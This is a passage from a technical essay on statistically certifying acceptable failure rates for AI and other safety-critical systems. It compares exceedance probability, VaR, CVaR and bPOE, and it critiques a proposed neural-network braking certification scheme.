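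Adding a probability to the definition would not make it testable. Suppose California tolerated one such incident in 1,000 years from a model with a billion uses a day, or about 2.7 incidents in 10¹⁵ uses. Certifying that rate by direct observation at δ = 0.05 would take 3,000 years of the model's entire traffic without an incident. Testers therefore have to measure something more frequent, such as success at the separate steps of a dangerous task, and justify the assumptions that connect those measurements to the incident.

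### Matching a requirement to a quantity

A requirement that at most a share p of uses cause a loss above x limits the exceedance probability at x to p. Equivalently, VaR at level 1 − p must be at most x. Certifying either bound is enough to show that the requirement is met.

A certificate that CVaR at level 1 − p is at most x, or that bPOE at x is at most p, is also sufficient, but stricter than the requirement. System A, for example, meets a limit of 1% on the probability of losses above 1 but fails both of these tests.

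Minimising CVaR can even lead to choosing a design that breaks the requirement. Royset compares two designs that fail when a measured response is above 0. The first fails with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.31, but the worst 10% of responses average 0.58 for the first and 0.28 for the second. A designer who minimises this average, which is the CVaR at 0.9, would choose the second design, although only the first meets a limit of 0.3 on the probability of failure.

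This reversal depends on the tail mass. In the example, bPOE at 0 is about 0.56 for the first design and 0.59 for the second, so it ranks them in the same order as failure probability does. For both designs, the worst 10% of outcomes are all failures, so CVaR at 0.9 does not depend on how often they fail beyond that 10%.

Other requirements call for other quantities:

| Requirement | Quantity to certify |
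|---|---|
| At most a share p of uses may cause a loss above x | Exceedance probability at x, or VaR at level 1 − p |
| Each of several severities has its own maximum rate | Exceedance curve at those severities |
| Average harm per use must stay within a budget | Mean loss |
| The worst share β of outcomes may average at most x | CVaR at level 1 − β, or bPOE at x |

A limit on average harm makes sense when somebody pays for all of the harm. If an operator can afford average compensation of $50,000 per million uses, the mean loss can be at most $0.05 per use. System A just meets this limit, while system B would cost an average of $50 million per million uses. The mean is CVaR with β = 1, so the same methods can certify it, and they need a loss ceiling for the same reason.

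A limit on the average of bad cases is reasonable when people can tolerate some bad cases but want to limit their combined harm. For example, a city might require that the slowest 1% of ambulance responses be no more than ten minutes late on average. A failure-rate certificate for delays above ten minutes would not be enough, because it would not limit how long those delays could be.

### Pass-or-fail losses

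If every outcome is simply a pass or a failure, the choice between these quantities hardly matters. Let the loss be 1 for a failure, with probability p, and 0 otherwise. If β is at least p, the worst share β contains all the failures and its average is p/β. If β is smaller, it contains only failures. So

CVaR at level 1 − β = min(1, p/β).

If p > 0, setting p/β equal to a threshold x gives an upper bPOE of p/x for every x from p to 1. VaR at level 1 − β is 0 if p ≤ β and 1 otherwise.

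All of these figures depend only on p. A CVaR limit of c, with c below 1, is a failure-rate limit of βc, and a bPOE limit of β at threshold x is a failure-rate limit of βx. A tester can certify the failure rate with the exact binomial method and then convert the bound without losing anything. The reverse conversion does not always work, because VaR shows only whether p is above β, and CVaR stays at 1 once p reaches β.

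Basu's tests of an assistant that reuses stored answers show that treating CVaR as a separate problem can make certification harder. The loss was 1 for a wrongly reused answer and 0 otherwise. On two real datasets, a CVaR bound with β = 0.2 certified no reuse at limits from 1% to 20%. On the larger dataset, the exact binomial method certified some reuse at each of these limits.

With β = 0.2, the same numerical limit is five times as strict for CVaR as for the failure rate, so a CVaR of at most 0.10 means that at most 2% of requests receive a wrongly reused answer. The binomial method certified that rate while allowing reuse for 59.1% of requests, and dividing its bound by 0.2 gives a certified bound on CVaR. Basu's CVaR bound failed because its margin for sampling error was about 0.40, twice the loosest limit.

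Basu recommends CVaR when some group of requests has a higher error rate. CVaR bounds the error rate in any group that makes up at least 20% of requests, but the overall failure rate already gives the same bound, because in the worst case every error falls in one group.

### Uses, hours and fleets

A failure rate of one in a million per use gives one expected failure in a million uses. If the uses are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

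1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If each use fails with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in N uses is at most Np, whether or not the failures are independent. A failure rate of one in 100 million per use therefore keeps the probability of any failure over a million uses to at most 1%.

Dependence between failures changes how they cluster but not their expected number. If a million copies of a program always meet the same conditions, they may all fail together with probability one in a million. The chance of any failure is then far below the 63% for independent failures. If a simultaneous failure of every copy is worse than a million separate failures, the requirement should limit the whole fleet's loss in a day. Each test run must then simulate a day of the fleet's operation, because tests of single uses would not reveal the clustering.

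The aviation limits show how much fleet size matters. The FAA says a catastrophic failure condition that meets its limit is not expected to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in total. A condition with a rate of one in a billion per hour has about a 6% chance of occurring in that time, which fits the FAA's description. But if the aircraft type has 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of accidents across the fleet is six.

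VaR needs a similar conversion. Suppose an operator wants a 95% chance that no loss in a year of 1,000 uses exceeds x. A per-use VaR at level 0.95 is too weak, because the losses from about 50 uses a year could exceed it. Dividing the permitted 5% by 1,000 uses gives a tail probability of 0.00005 per use, so the tester should certify VaR at level 0.99995.

The operator has to multiply p by the number of uses, but not the error probability δ, because the certificate is either true or false for the system. If it is true, the same bound on p holds for every use.

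### The chance of passing the test and then failing

An authority may want to know how likely it is that a system passes the test and then fails on its next use. This depends on both p and δ. Let r be the system's true failure rate and A(r) the probability that the test accepts it. If r is fixed and the next use is independent of the test, the probability of both events is

r · A(r).

If r is at most p, the product is at most p. If r is above p, a valid test accepts the system with probability at most δ, so the product is at most δ. Either way, the probability is at most the larger of p and δ.

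With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this general bound is 0.05. An authority can reach it with an absurd procedure, ignoring all test data and accepting 5% of systems at random. This procedure satisfies the formal definition of δ, and a system that always fails would be accepted and fail with probability 0.05.

Sensible tests make this probability much lower. If the authority accepts a system only after n runs without a failure, A(r) is (1 − r)ⁿ. The product r(1 − r)ⁿ is largest at r = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 0.37/n. For the 2,995 runs that certify a rate of one in 1,000, the maximum is about one in 8,100. The probability is low because the systems that fail most often are the least likely to pass.

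This combined probability cannot replace the original requirement. Requiring only 368 runs without a failure brings it below one in 1,000. But a system that fails once in 369 uses, almost three times the permitted rate, would pass that shorter test 37% of the time. The combined probability is low only because it includes the 63% chance that the system is rejected, which does not protect the users of a system that has passed.

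It also covers only one use. The probability that a system completes n runs without failing and then fails at least once in the next n uses can be as high as 25%. Over the next 10n uses, it can reach 72%. The system that reaches 72% has a true failure rate of about 0.24/n, far below the certified limit of 3/n. Most of the risk over a long period can therefore come from the failures that p permits, and reducing δ alone would not remove that risk.

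### A proposal for AI certification

Levy and Perl point out that major AI regulatory frameworks, such as the EU AI Act, do not define acceptable risk in numbers. They propose that an authority set the acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances that a system must withstand. The developer would then use statistical tests to show that the system complies. This correctly separates the value judgement from the measurement, and exceedance probability is the right quantity for the stated requirement.

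Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which must recognise pedestrians despite glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. The permitted failure rate is one in a billion per operating hour. The proposed test works as follows:

1. Draw images that the neural network classifies correctly, and make many randomly disturbed copies of each.
2. Record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy.
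3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary.
4. Use the normal curve to estimate the probability that a disturbance causes a wrong classification.
5. Average these probabilities over the images and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

The test measures errors per disturbed image, while the requirement limits failures per hour. If the car classifies ten images a second and every error counts as a failure, the limit per image is about 2.8 in 10¹⁴. If only a long series of errors prevents braking, the limit could be much looser, but the tester would need to know how errors cluster. Levy and Perl weight each disturbance by how often it occurs, and give constant sensor noise a weight of 1. Using that weight to calculate an hourly rate would treat an hour of noisy images as a single opportunity to fail.

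The sample also leaves out images that the network gets wrong without any disturbance. A network that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear conditions could therefore be certified for a failure rate of one in a billion.

Even without these problems, Hoeffding's inequality would require an impractically large sample. Levy and Perl say that a developer can use the inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, and their example uses a 99% confidence level and a rate of one in a billion. For those values, the test would need 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if every estimated error probability is 0. At a million images a second, it would take about 73,000 years. Gaffke's bound on the mean would need only about 4.6 billion images, but neither method accounts for errors in the estimated probabilities.

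Those errors could be far larger than the permitted rate. For a normal distribution, the value exceeded with a probability of one in a billion is about six standard deviations above the mean. A sample of ordinary size contains no data there, so a test for normality can't confirm the shape of the curve. In one check against exact results for a language model, the estimates differed from the true values by 0.10 and 0.17 percentage points. This is accurate enough for many purposes, but the larger error is 1.7 million times the permitted rate.

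Uncertainty about an assumption can also dominate the risk. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the normal curve is badly wrong and the true failure rate is one in a million. That possibility alone adds one in 100 million to the assessor's probability of failure, which is ten times the limit.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee depends on normality and that random sampling can miss a narrow region of failures. They suggest handling non-normal scores by narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores are normal, and marking the rest of the range as uncertified. But the authority chose the original range to represent real use, so a certificate for a narrower range does not show that the system meets the authority's requirement. If the developer uses the same data to choose the range and to certify the system, the stated error probability is also invalid.

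Repeating the test may neither confirm nor defeat a certificate, although they also say it does one or the other. The repeated test can produce an upper bound above the limit just because the sample is small or unlucky. To show that the system violates the requirement, a tester needs a lower bound above the limit.

The authority could limit failures per emergency, a requirement that direct testing can check. Suppose a car needs emergency braking once in ten years, and the authority tolerates one failure to brake per 100,000 years of driving. The system may then fail in one emergency in 10,000. About 30,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure would certify this rate at δ = 0.05, with no assumption about the distribution of confidence scores. The runs would test the whole system, from the camera to the brakes, including cases where the network misses a pedestrian in clear conditions.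 Unnecessary braking would need a separate limit per hour, because it can happen at any time.
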